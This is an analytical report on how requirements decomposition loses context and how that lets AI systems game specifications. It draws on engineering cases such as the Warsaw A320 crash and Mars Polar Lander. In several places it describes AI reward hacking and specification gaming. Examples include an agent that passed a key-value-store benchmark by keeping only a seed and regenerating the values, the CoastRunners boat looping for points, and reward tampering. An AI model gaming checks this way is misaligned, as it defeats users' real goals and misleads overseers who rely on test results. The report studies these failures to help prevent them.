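# Intent lost in requirements decomposition as a source of specification gaming

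## What refinement and specification gaming are, and the argument that joins them

Requirements engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering in which people find out what others want from a system and turn it into statements that builders can work to and check. Specification gaming is behaviour, usually of an AI system, that satisfies such a statement as written but defeats the purpose behind it. The two subjects developed in separate literatures, but an argument connects them. Turning a wish into something checkable takes several steps, each of which can drop some of the context in which the wish made sense. The dropped context may be what would have ruled out the gaming. If this argument is right, people who write objectives for AI systems can draw on decades of engineering practice. Otherwise, they would do better to work on something else, such as sturdier checking programs.

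### From a wish to a number

A system's stakeholders (users, customers, operators, regulators) rarely provide a finished list of requirements, so requirements engineers interview and observe them, a process called elicitation. The engineers then resolve conflicts, write the requirements down, check them with the stakeholders and update the document as wishes change. Throughout, this work involves two kinds of checking, whose usual slogans appear in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of more than 100 participants. Verification compares the system with its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation compares both the specification and the system with what people need ("did I build the right system?"), so a product can pass verification completely and still fail validation.

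Refinement, also called decomposition, is the step between the wish and the check. It replaces a goal with more concrete sub-goals or measures that together should secure it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that follows one goal all the way to a check. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that stores pieces of data under labels and returns them on request. The paper does not state every link between the goal and the check, so the wording in the right-hand column is illustrative.

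| Step | What it is | In the key-value store |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What stakeholders want to be true in the world, including what they would insist on if someone asked | Programs get back whatever they stored, and get it fast |
| Requirement | A statement of a condition in the world that the system should bring about or preserve | Clients can retrieve their data, and the store serves more requests per second than before |
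| Specification | A statement of what the machine itself must do or score, in terms someone can check | A "get" returns the value that the test workload put under that label |
| Measure | A procedure that checks and counts | A benchmark sends generated values, compares the replies and times them |
| Score | The number that guides the search | Operations per second |

The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test without storing the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the agent's program kept only a seed, the starting number from which a generator produces the rest, and recomputed each value when the benchmark read it.

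Two things had gone missing on the way down. Nobody had written that a store must keep arbitrary values, which few people would think to say ("certainly we didn't!", Krentsel and colleagues admit). And the benchmark rested on an assumption that its values could stand in for real ones. Krentsel and colleagues call the missing statement a requirement gap and the false assumption a model gap, and they point out that repairing either leaves the other open: a more realistic workload would not add the missing requirement, and a better requirement would not make the test values less predictable. (They use "requirements" for everything on record, so their requirement gap can open at the requirement or at the specification.)

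A domain assumption is a statement about the world that must be true for meeting the specification to achieve the requirement. In this report, "context" means domain assumptions together with the reasons for a measure, unstated constraints, the relations among the parts of a goal, and the limits within which a measure is valid. We can state precisely, in logic, what it means for a set of sub-goals and domain assumptions to guarantee the goal above it.

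The distinction between requirements and specifications goes back to a 1995 account by the software engineer Michael Jackson. Requirements concern the world, while specifications concern only the part of it where world and machine meet, so turning a requirement into a specification always loses something. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) applies this account to machine learning. Its example is fairness, which is not directly observable, so a developer who wants to measure it has to pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the goal's place, and assume that the two go together. Developers of language models do the same when they split "a good answer" into a rubric, a list of separately checked and weighted criteria, and train on the total score.

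### Specification gaming

The definition of specification gaming in general use comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples. When the specification is a training reward, specification gaming is more commonly called reward hacking.

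OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example of specification gaming. An agent learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a numerical reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

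OpenAI also attributed the mistake to the researchers' assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. That is a domain assumption, and it holds well enough for human players. Krakovna and colleagues instead describe the case as badly designed reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. By OpenAI's account, though, the game's makers had designed the score for a different purpose, and the researchers adopted it rather than designing rewards themselves.

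Other cases involve a missing clause. In a Lego task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one. Either requirement is easy to leave out. Krakovna and colleagues trace still other cases to faults in a simulator, such as the simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They consider the root problem to be the designer's false assumption about the simulator's physics, and such assumptions mostly concern details that never occurred to anyone.

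They add that whether this is a problem depends on what one wants. An agent that exploits a loophole is good news to someone testing a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm works. But if the goal is stacked blocks, the quality of the specification matters more as the algorithm improves, since a better algorithm may find an intricate wrong solution that a poorer one would have missed.

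### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, writing with DeepMind's safety team in 2018, gave AI safety researchers three terms for locating such failures. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is the hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, which here are to move the mug within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer puts into the system, which might be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does. The example formula already omits part of the ideal specification, since it has no term for whether the mug breaks, though Rudner and Toner do not point this out.

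Their second example involves only people. Managers want staff to understand a topic (ideal), so they require everyone to attend a training once a year (design), and the staff attend but mostly ignore it (revealed).

Refinement turns the ideal specification into the design specification. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, locate misspecification in this step, between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) credits Ortega and Maini with a broader notion, the divergence between the intended goal and the observed behaviour. That notion is too broad here because it includes failures that lost context can't explain. A robot may break a mug because the design specification never mentioned breakage, or because the robot learned a good specification badly, and lost context can explain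 only the first case.

Several neighbouring failures therefore need separating from specification gaming.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. Suppose the boat's designers had rewarded only finishing the race, but every training course happened to run east. The boat could learn to head east, collect full reward throughout training, and miss the finish on the first course that turned west. Kenton and colleagues discuss this as the inner alignment problem, in which the goal a model has learned may differ from the one it was rewarded for, and the difference shows only outside the training conditions. Rohin Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper on such cases is subtitled "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". The distinction between this failure and a wrong specification is not sharp, because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training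 environment as part of the specification.

Reward tampering is interference with the specification itself or with the channel that carries the score. In the extreme case, a system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward. Krakovna and colleagues list tampering as one of three challenges within specification gaming, while Kenton and colleagues treat it as separate because it can arise even when the objective is correct. Treating it as separate seems better, because an agent that rewrites its score has not satisfied the specification as written. Some cases will still be borderline, because a designer who took for granted that the agent could not reach the score left a domain assumption unstated.

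Another kind of failure is verifier error, in which the verifier, the program or model that decides whether a result meets a criterion, judges wrongly even though the criterion is sound. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking with the example of a race, a fault in which two parts of a program touch the same data at once and the outcome depends on timing. If tests miss a race they should have caught, the verifier has failed, and a formal proof could in principle prevent that. If an agent removes the locks that prevent races in order to gain speed, and the tests accept the result because their workload never includes the conditions that would expose the race, that is reward hacking. Many people use the term more loosely and would also apply it to an agent that exploits a buggy checker.

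Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for a problem that can arise when developers add metrics for properties such as fairness or robustness to a main task metric such as accuracy. It occurs when improving one added metric worsens the task metric or another added metric. They distinguish this from a faulty main objective and from failing to specify a desirable property at all. A second metric can expose specification overfitting but may not expose other kinds of gaming, since the key-value store passed every test it had. They surveyed 74 highly cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured such additional properties. Sixty-two tried to improve the added metric, and 48 examined how the attempt affected other metrics. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the added metric, and few stated the scope and assumptions behind their formulas.

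### The argument in four premises

Earlier work has linked the two fields from both sides. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020) discussed two stock stories from the AI safety literature, King Midas and the superintelligent system that is ordered to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. They read both as imprecisely stated requirements and named ambiguity and incompleteness as the main concerns. Formal logic helps with ambiguity, though someone must still tie the symbol for "paperclip" to actual paperclips. They saw no general solution for incompleteness and tentatively concluded that a perfect specification may not be possible. Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, started from machine learning. In a 2020 essay, Kästner compared a trained model to a specification derived from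 data, which makes asking whether the model is right a matter of validation. The seminar slides *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (El-Soufi and Fleischmann, 2020) similarly note that if the implementation is correct and the result is wrong, the model may be the wrong one.

Since then, AI agents have begun to work directly from written requirements. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that this makes requirements engineering more important, because language models do not negotiate requirements or infer an organization's implicit objectives by themselves. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent an intention as a collection of specific requirements and study when success on the requirements used in training extends to others. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture the intention faithfully. Krentsel and colleagues come closest to the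 full argument, because they attribute reward hacking to omissions in the requirements or in the assumptions about the environment. But they argue from individual cases, which cannot show how often refinement causes such omissions.

The argument has four premises. In the third, "optimizer" means any process that searches for behaviour that scores high on a specification, such as reinforcement learning or an agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass.

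1. Refinement regularly drops context.
2. The dropped context is what would have ruled out the exploits.
3. A strong optimizer finds and uses whatever the specification no longer rules out.
4. Practices that keep the context would therefore reduce gaming.

The claim that refinement regularly drops context is about frequency, so anecdotes will not settle it. Studies of real projects could, if they compared what stakeholders knew or wanted at the start with what reached the people who built and tested the system, and found reasons and assumptions missing in a large share of cases. The claim would be weaker if most of that context survived in documents or colleagues' memories, or if most of the missing context had never existed. Krentsel and colleagues mention a stakeholder who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Elicitation missed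 something if the stakeholder would have asked for approval when questioned earlier, but otherwise there was nothing for refinement to drop.

Testing the second premise requires working backwards from known exploits. For each one, we look for a reason, assumption or constraint that someone held before the refinement and that forbids the exploit, put it back into the specification, and see whether the exploit is still rewarded. Cases where this fails count against the premise: exploits of faulty verifiers, tampering, and especially exploits that the specification or the instructions already explicitly prohibited. It would also count against the premise if projects lost plenty of context but the losses mostly produced ordinary disappointments, such as software nobody likes, and few exploits.

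The third premise can be tested by holding the specification fixed and varying the strength of the optimizer. If gaming grows as agents search longer or become more capable, that would support the premise. But more capable systems might instead fill in what the specification omits. Krentsel and colleagues think that human developers do this, and that an experienced engineer would probably have rejected a store that saves no data, whatever its benchmark score. A model trained on most of what engineers have written might learn to do the same, in which case omissions would matter less as models improve.

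The fourth premise follows from the other three only if people can also recover the context with reasonable effort and put it in a form that affects what the optimizer does. Recording a reason may change nothing if it doesn't affect the score. The best evidence would be controlled comparisons of the same optimizer on the same task, with and without the added context, in which a judge who knows the intent assesses the results without relying on the score. Gaming that continued at the same rate, or only moved to something else nobody had written down, would count against the premise.

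## When a refined specification is faithful to the goal

A specification is faithful to its goal if meeting it is enough to bring the goal about, given how the world works. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson reduced this idea to one line in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). By Zave's account, the meaning of refinement was one of several basic matters that had puzzled them, and they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood these matters better. Their condition is:

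S, K ⊢ R

In the formula S, K ⊢ R, S is the specification, K the domain assumptions (Zave and Jackson call them domain knowledge) and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means "entail", so anyone who accepts S and K can deduce R by logic alone. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the formula to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

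### A lift and an airliner

Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) applies the condition to a lift, writing E (for environment) in place of K. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone pressed the button. The controlling computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification has to be written in those terms: start the motor upwards, wait until the floor's sensor comes on, then stop the motor. Two facts about the equipment make this enough. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, which leaves it a quarter of an inch short. If wear lengthened that last stretch to 12 inches, the computer would still do everything in S, but the car would stop nearly four inches too high.

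Jackson insists that the condition is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if K and S hold, then R holds" could be true because of some fact about the world that nobody wrote down. Entailment requires that R follow from K and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so the project's documents are incomplete if a reader has to know anything else to see why the specification achieves its purpose.

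The standard example of a failure is a landing in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people aboard. Besides wheel brakes, an A320 uses ground spoilers and thrust reversers to slow down. The spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway, and the reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it deployed in flight, so the A320's automatic systems were designed to keep both locked until the aircraft had landed. No sensor detects landing directly, so the systems used other conditions instead. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) lists them. The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on the shock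 absorber of each main landing gear or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both gears. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. The crew could not override either lock.

Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so they came in fast. They also banked right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels took another nine seconds to come down firmly enough to register, and by then 1,275 metres of runway remained. The wings were still producing so much lift that little weight rested on the wheels. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, adds that the tyres on the runway were sliding on a film of water and never reached the required speed.

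| | Statement | During the nine seconds |
|---|---|---|
| S | Spoilers extend on request only if both shock absorbers are compressed or both wheel speeds exceed 72 knots; reversers deploy on request only if both shock absorbers are compressed | Held |
| K | An aircraft that is on the runway meets those conditions | False |
| R | An aircraft that is on the runway can use its spoilers and reversers | Failed |

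The converse of K is that an aircraft which meets the conditions is on the runway. This converse held at Warsaw, and it prevents deployment in flight. A stand-in for something unobservable can therefore be wrong in two ways, and designers who tighten it against one error usually make the other more likely.

Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the designers implicitly relied on the false domain property that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. This accounts for the wheel-speed condition but not for the load on the shock absorbers, which alone governed the reversers. The false assumption was also not the only factor in the crash. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop, measured from the start of the runway, and that removing only the braking delay would have cut this to 2,745 metres, just short of the runway's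 end. A runway without standing water, or a speed within Lufthansa's limits, would also have prevented the accident, and Leyman declined to single out one cause. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that the design had limited their use of the braking systems.

Tests of the software against S would have found nothing wrong. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, separates four questions that such tests tend to run together:

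- Does the program satisfy S?
- Do S and K together secure R?
- Have we found all the relevant requirements?
- Have we found all the relevant domain properties?

A machine might check whether a program satisfies S, and logic can settle whether S and K guarantee R, but no calculation can show that a list of requirements or domain properties is complete. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, conclude that people can only check completeness relative to criteria they have chosen, since a specification that covered every eventuality would take perfect foresight. So a proof of S, K ⊢ R is only as good as R and K, which both had gaps in the case of the key-value store that kept no data.

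### Refinement in several steps

Several layers usually separate a stakeholder's goal from the machine, and the same kind of argument has to link each layer to the one above. In van Lamsweerde's account, the engineer moves down these layers by replacing anything in a requirement that the machine cannot sense or control with a proxy that it can. With each replacement, the engineer also adds an assumption that the proxy and the original correspond.

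The running example in *From Worlds to Machines* is an automatic handbrake. The goal at the top is that the brake releases when, and only when, the driver wants to start. No sensor detects wanting, so the refinement goes through three links:

1. The brake releases if and only if the engine is speeding up.
2. The engine speeds up if and only if someone presses the accelerator.
3. Someone presses the accelerator if and only if the driver wants to start.

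The software only sets the brake variable to "off" when the engine-speed variable reads "up". Everything else is an assumption about sensors, the engine or the driver. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about what people and other components will do "expectations", and separates them from physical laws, which nobody needs to enforce.

Darimont and van Lamsweerde set out formal tests for a refinement in 1996. The tests apply when an engineer refines a goal G into sub-goals G₁ to Gₙ, given a set Dom of domain properties and assumptions.

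- *Completeness:* the sub-goals and Dom together entail G.
- *Consistency:* the sub-goals and Dom do not contradict one another.
- *Minimality:* if any one sub-goal is taken away, the remaining ones and Dom no longer entail G.

Consistency is required because contradictory statements entail everything, so a refinement that contradicted itself would automatically pass the completeness test. People do write such refinements. Ladkin and Sieker quote Jackson's summary of work on a flight guidance system whose engineers expected its requirements to be complete, unambiguous and consistent. When the engineers translated the requirements into logic and checked them against a model of the system, they had to change virtually all of them.

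The handbrake refinement passes the completeness test, since the three links yield the goal by substitution. But on a hot day, when the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up to drive it and the brake releases although nobody has touched the accelerator. The consistency test could have exposed this, but only if someone had first written down that air conditioning speeds up the engine even when nobody presses the accelerator. Van Lamsweerde remarks that air conditioning seems totally unrelated to handbrakes, so an engineer would have little reason to mention it in a handbrake project. Obstacle analysis, which searches systematically for ways an assumption could fail, is meant to find such cases.

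The minimality test can remove useful checks when the assumptions are doubtful, because a check that is redundant if the assumptions are true may be the only protection if one of them is false. In the key-value store example, the goal is that programs get back whatever they stored. If correct replies to the test workload guarantee correct replies in general, then answering the test workload correctly is the only sub-goal needed. The minimality test would reject a second sub-goal, that the program must keep the values it receives, because it adds nothing to the proof. But this second sub-goal would have ruled out the exploit.

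### Goals that can only be met well enough

All of this assumes that a goal is either met or not. Jackson lists "The operator interface must be easy to learn" among the things people call requirements, but was inclined to leave it out of the theory. Requirements engineers call goals like this, which have no sharp line between met and unmet, softgoals. Designers "satisfice" a softgoal, Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough instead of searching for the best. In the framework that John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon published in 1992, sub-goals help or hurt a softgoal, more or less strongly, rather than entail it. For example, short menus make an interface easier to learn. Removing half its functions does too, but hurts other goals.

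Much of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful answer, a clear summary, or readable code, is a softgoal. For softgoals, nobody can prove that S and K entail R. The most anyone can do is argue that an answer which satisfies the rubric is probably good, and that argument has weak points that a proof would not.

A score can also lose the information in "well enough." Suppose someone wants an explanation thorough enough for a beginner, and the measure gives a point for every relevant fact. The measure leaves out when more facts stop helping and which other goals they start to hurt, such as readability. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) try to restore such a stopping point in the design of AI agents. Citing Simon, they treat even mathematically optimal execution as a failure if it gives the user too much cause for regret.

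### What refinement can drop

We can now be more exact about the five kinds of context.

Easterbrook imagines a customer who insists that software be written in Java because the only programmers available to maintain it know Java. If the specification keeps "written in Java" but loses the reason, a supplier could write the program in another language and convert it automatically into Java that no person can read. The program would meet the requirement, but the customer's programmers couldn't maintain it. The formula S, K ⊢ R has no place for reasons. It can be valid without anyone knowing why R is worth having, so no logical test will reveal that a reason is missing.

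A developer can also keep asking for the reason behind each requirement indefinitely. In a passage that Ladkin and Sieker reproduce, Jackson imagines a developer writing software for a zoo's coin-operated turnstile who asks why the zoo charges for entry, then why its owners want revenue, and so on until the developer is booking the owners a spiritual retreat. Jackson advises stopping at the limits of the customer's authority and responsibility. In this example, the customer is the manager of visitor admissions, who is responsible for how visitors are treated at the gate but cannot abolish the entrance fee.

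**Domain assumptions.** The same turnstile takes two coins per visitor. A developer who expects each visitor to pay and then walk through might write software that enforces the order coin, coin, pass. If a teacher then puts in forty coins as fast as possible while twenty children try to follow one another through, the software would keep out children whose entry had been paid for. Jackson's remedy is to include the visitors in the description of the problem, so that the developer has to think about how they behave.

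**Unstated constraints.** Almohammadi and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital agent that monitors patients and can act without a clinician. It misclassifies a rare, harmless heart irregularity as cardiac arrest and gives a high-voltage shock. They consider its functional requirement satisfied. Nobody had required the agent to check whether calling a human would be safer, although any nurse would have insisted on it. Unlike a missing domain assumption, this gap is in R, so a better description of the world would not have filled it.

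A faithful specification also preserves the relations among its parts. The zoo's turnstile has two requirements: nobody enters without paying, and everyone who has paid may enter. A gate welded shut meets the first, and an open gap in the fence meets the second. The zoo needs both at once, but that is easy to lose when each requirement becomes a separate item, particularly if someone later adds up the scores. Priority gets lost in a similar way. The computer scientist David Harel found three rules about a single alarm in three places in the documents for a chemical plant. One called for a message to the operator whenever the system signalled HOT. Another added the condition that the temperature exceed 60 degrees. A third concerned the maximum temperature and had an exception for when no operator was on site, with an exception to that exception. Each rule may have made sense to its author,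 but nothing in the documents showed which one took precedence.

A measure or assumption may be sound within a range and useless outside it. Leyman calculated that the A320's landing logic worked at airspeeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots when they expected windshear, which left a margin of 3 knots. Airbus's own manual allowed 15, which left 8. The Warsaw flight reached 29 knots above the normal approach speed. Anyone who set a speed rule without knowing the 23-knot limit could use up the margin without noticing.

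A missing fact can often fit more than one category. The 23-knot limit, for example, is also a domain assumption about how the aircraft settles on the runway. Sorting the missing facts is still useful because each category needs a different remedy. Listing assumptions will not restore a missing priority, and a set of requirements can be complete without giving the reasons for any of them.

### Lost, never known, ambiguous or out of date

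A specification can have a gap even if refinement dropped nothing. Easterbrook gives the example of a door that unlocks for anyone who enters a valid password, where the aim is to admit only authorized people. This works if those people remember their passwords and keep them secret, as they mostly do in an office. It fails in a care home for the elderly, where the residents cannot remember their passwords and share them with each other. The table lists four hypothetical ways for a care home to end up with such a door.

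| | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A nurse told the analyst that residents forget passwords, and the analyst's report left it out | A record that reached the programmer |
| Absence | Nobody involved knew how residents would cope with passwords | A trial with a few residents |
| Ambiguity | To the manager "authorized" included visiting relatives, and to the programmer it did not | A definition tied to something people can observe |
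| Later change | The door worked well in an office, and the building then became a care home | A review of the assumptions when the use changed |

Only cases of loss fully support the premise that refinement drops context. Loss also includes knowledge that somebody had but nobody asked about, such as the nurse's knowledge if the analyst had never spoken to the nurse. If nobody had the knowledge, the project needed to run an experiment rather than keep a better record.

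Ambiguity is harder to classify, because the refined specification keeps the goal's words but loses their meaning. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written a "designation", a rule for recognizing in the physical world when the valve counts as shut. Jackson concedes that designations are always imperfect, and that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

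In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur denied that documents could hold everything that matters about a program. He argued that the real product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, which he called their theory of the program, and that program text and documentation are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world matters it deals with, why each part is as it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

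Naur's main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A second team wanted to extend it, and had the full documentation and advice from the original programmers. The team several times proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's design, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities that made those additions unnecessary. The original programmers saw the problem immediately and found simple solutions within the existing design. Naur concluded that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is strictly impossible.

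A few cases from one person's experience cannot prove that something is impossible, and these cases concern program design more than the wishes of stakeholders. The compiler story does suggest a narrower point that seems right. The original programmers could not, or at least did not, write down in advance everything the second team would need, but they could judge a concrete proposal as soon as they saw it. Stakeholders often seem to be in the same position, so the fourth premise, that practices which keep the context would reduce gaming, would need a qualification. Writing more down would recover part of the context, but some of the rest would come out only when people who understand the goal look at actual results.

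### Where in the chain the loss occurs

Social scientists have a related problem because they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or prejudice. Hanna Wallach and colleagues brought a four-level framework from social science to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). The table applies those levels to the A320 and to an imagined rubric for medical answers.

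| Level | What it is | The A320 | A medical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole range of meanings people attach to a term | Having landed | What patients, doctors and regulators understand by a good answer |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition | The main wheels bear weight or are spinning fast | Accurate, complete, and clear about when to see a doctor |
| Instrument | The procedure that measures it | Switches on the shock absorbers and sensors on the wheels | A rubric, and a model that applies it |
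| Score | What the instrument produces | Locked or unlocked | 0.85 |

The levels correspond to intent, requirement, specification and score, but only roughly, because a requirement is a condition that someone wants to bring about, whereas a concept is only something to be measured. The framework still helps to locate a fault. At Warsaw the switches worked, but the definition did not cover an aircraft skimming along a wet runway on one main wheel. The definition of a shut valve was clear at Three Mile Island, but the instrument measured something else.

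Wallach and colleagues complain that people who evaluate AI systems often go straight from a background concept, such as a general idea of "reasoning" or "helpfulness", to an instrument, such as a benchmark, without writing down a definition in between. When the benchmark then rewards the wrong thing, nobody can tell whether the concept was poorly defined or the benchmark failed to match the definition. Lost context is also hard to trace, because the largest step in the refinement took place in somebody's head and left no document to compare with the result.

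### Assumptions that the optimizer makes false

At Warsaw, K failed because of water, wind and speed, without anything in the aircraft searching for situations in which the wheel sensor readings didn't match conditions on the runway. An optimizer does search, and the behavior it finds can make a previously true assumption false.

Jackson came close to this point in 1997. Installing a new system nearly always changes the environment, so the assumptions have to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running. Jackson says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. A simple case would be a navigation app that sends drivers down a side street because it is quiet, which is true only until enough drivers follow the advice. Jackson also defines an environment assertion as something known to be true "irrespective of the properties and behaviour of the machine",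 a definition that many assumptions behind AI objectives do not meet.

Take the assumption behind OpenAI's boat race, that players who score high also race well. Let H be the set of ways in which people ordinarily play the game, and B the far larger set of everything the controls allow. Watching people play can support this statement:

For every b in H, if b scores high, then b finishes the race well.

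The reward designer needed the same statement to hold for every b in B. Human play covers only part of B and provides little evidence about the rest, and a learning algorithm selects behaviour by its score, whether or not any person has played that way.

The key-value store is a purer case. Ordinary programs return the right values in a benchmark by storing them. As long as people write only such programs, predictable test values do no harm, and the assumption that they can stand in for real data is true in practice. The assumption became false when the agent wrote a program that exploited the predictability. By Jackson's definition, the assumption should never have been part of K, because its truth depended on the kind of program the machine ran. Without that assumption, passing the benchmark does not entail that the store keeps anyone's data.

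## How often projects lose intent: the field evidence

NASA's Mars Polar Lander began its descent on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. A review board set up by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that the lander probably switched off its engines 40 metres above the ground. The board compared the requirements that the systems engineers wrote with the ones that reached the programmers, so its findings bear directly on the premise that refinement regularly drops context.

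### One clause on the way to Mars

The lander had three folding legs, which were to open about 1,500 metres up, while the craft still hung from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software would cut the engines as soon as one sensor signalled contact. But the jolt of a leg opening could also set off its sensor, usually for 5 to 33 milliseconds.

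| What the systems engineers wrote | What reached the software requirements |
|---|---|
| Read each sensor 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere | Kept, as 100 readings a second during entry, descent and landing |
| The reason for starting early: to keep the load on the processor constant | Missing |
| Do not use the readings until the lander is 12 metres up (later changed to 40) | Missing |
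| Test each sensor before using it, and ignore any that seems to have failed | Kept |
| Treat two touchdown readings in a row from one sensor as a landing | Kept |

The programmers did know about the 40-metre limit. They prevented the software from cutting the engines above that height, but they let earlier touchdown readings count. If a jolt produced two touchdown readings in a row, the program set a flag to record a landing, and nothing cleared that flag. At 40 metres the program checked for sensors stuck in the "touchdown" state. The jolt had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. Because the flag was still set, the program then cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second. Engineers on the next lander fixed the fault with one line of code that reset the flag.

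Someone had known enough to prevent this, so it counts as a loss in the strict sense. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. Two weeks later the programmers went through the touchdown code with reviewers, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and nobody mentioned the signal. In June 1998 technicians opened the legs with the flight software running. This might have exposed the fault, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The testers worked from the software requirements, so they never checked the clause missing from them. The fault surfaced when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

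Restoring the clause might not have been enough. JPL thinks a test based on it could have caught the fault. But the systems engineers had never written down that the clause was meant to protect the lander from failed sensors and momentary false signals. A programmer could have read "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface" and concluded that code complied if it kept the engines on until the right height. A note that the legs jolt the sensors when opening would have been much harder to misread.

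The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause of its loss can only be inferred. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, called the evidence for early shutdown compelling but did not rule out other causes, such as a landing site too rough to survive. The clause's omission is documented regardless of what caused the loss.

The board found a second software fault with a different origin. If the lander received no commands for a set time, it was supposed to switch to a backup receiver. After landing, however, the program would start the countdown only once a command had arrived, so the countdown would never start if the receiver was already broken. The requirements closely resembled those of earlier planetary missions, and JPL traced the fault to the design. So even on this spacecraft, lost context accounts for only one of the two faults the board examined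 in detail.

### What practitioners report

Researchers have mostly studied lost intent by asking people about it. For *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) interviewed staff on 17 large projects and identified three problems: too few people understood the field in which the software would be used, requirements fluctuated and conflicted, and communication broke down. The projects were mostly military systems that took hundreds of people five years or more, according to Johnson's notes on the study, *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*. Johnson also quotes a passage that comes close to describing lost intent. Designers needed scenarios showing how people would use the system, but these "were too seldom passed from the customer to the developer".

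"Too seldom" is not a rate, and fluctuating requirements count as later change rather than loss. The interviews also showed that context can survive in one person's head. On about a third of the projects, one person with an exceptional grasp of the field had remarkable control over the direction and outcome, and colleagues sometimes described that person as having saved the system. One interviewee said that someone had spent a hundred million dollars to put that knowledge in the interviewee's head. A written specification for such a project can omit a great deal without much harm, at least until that person leaves, but an AI system trained on the same specification would not have that person to ask.

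Martine Devos, commenting on Johnson's notes, doubts that customers always have scenarios to pass on. Some don't know them, and some would rather not reveal the informal workarounds used alongside the official procedure. In other cases, the customer and developer begin to understand the problem only after they start building something.

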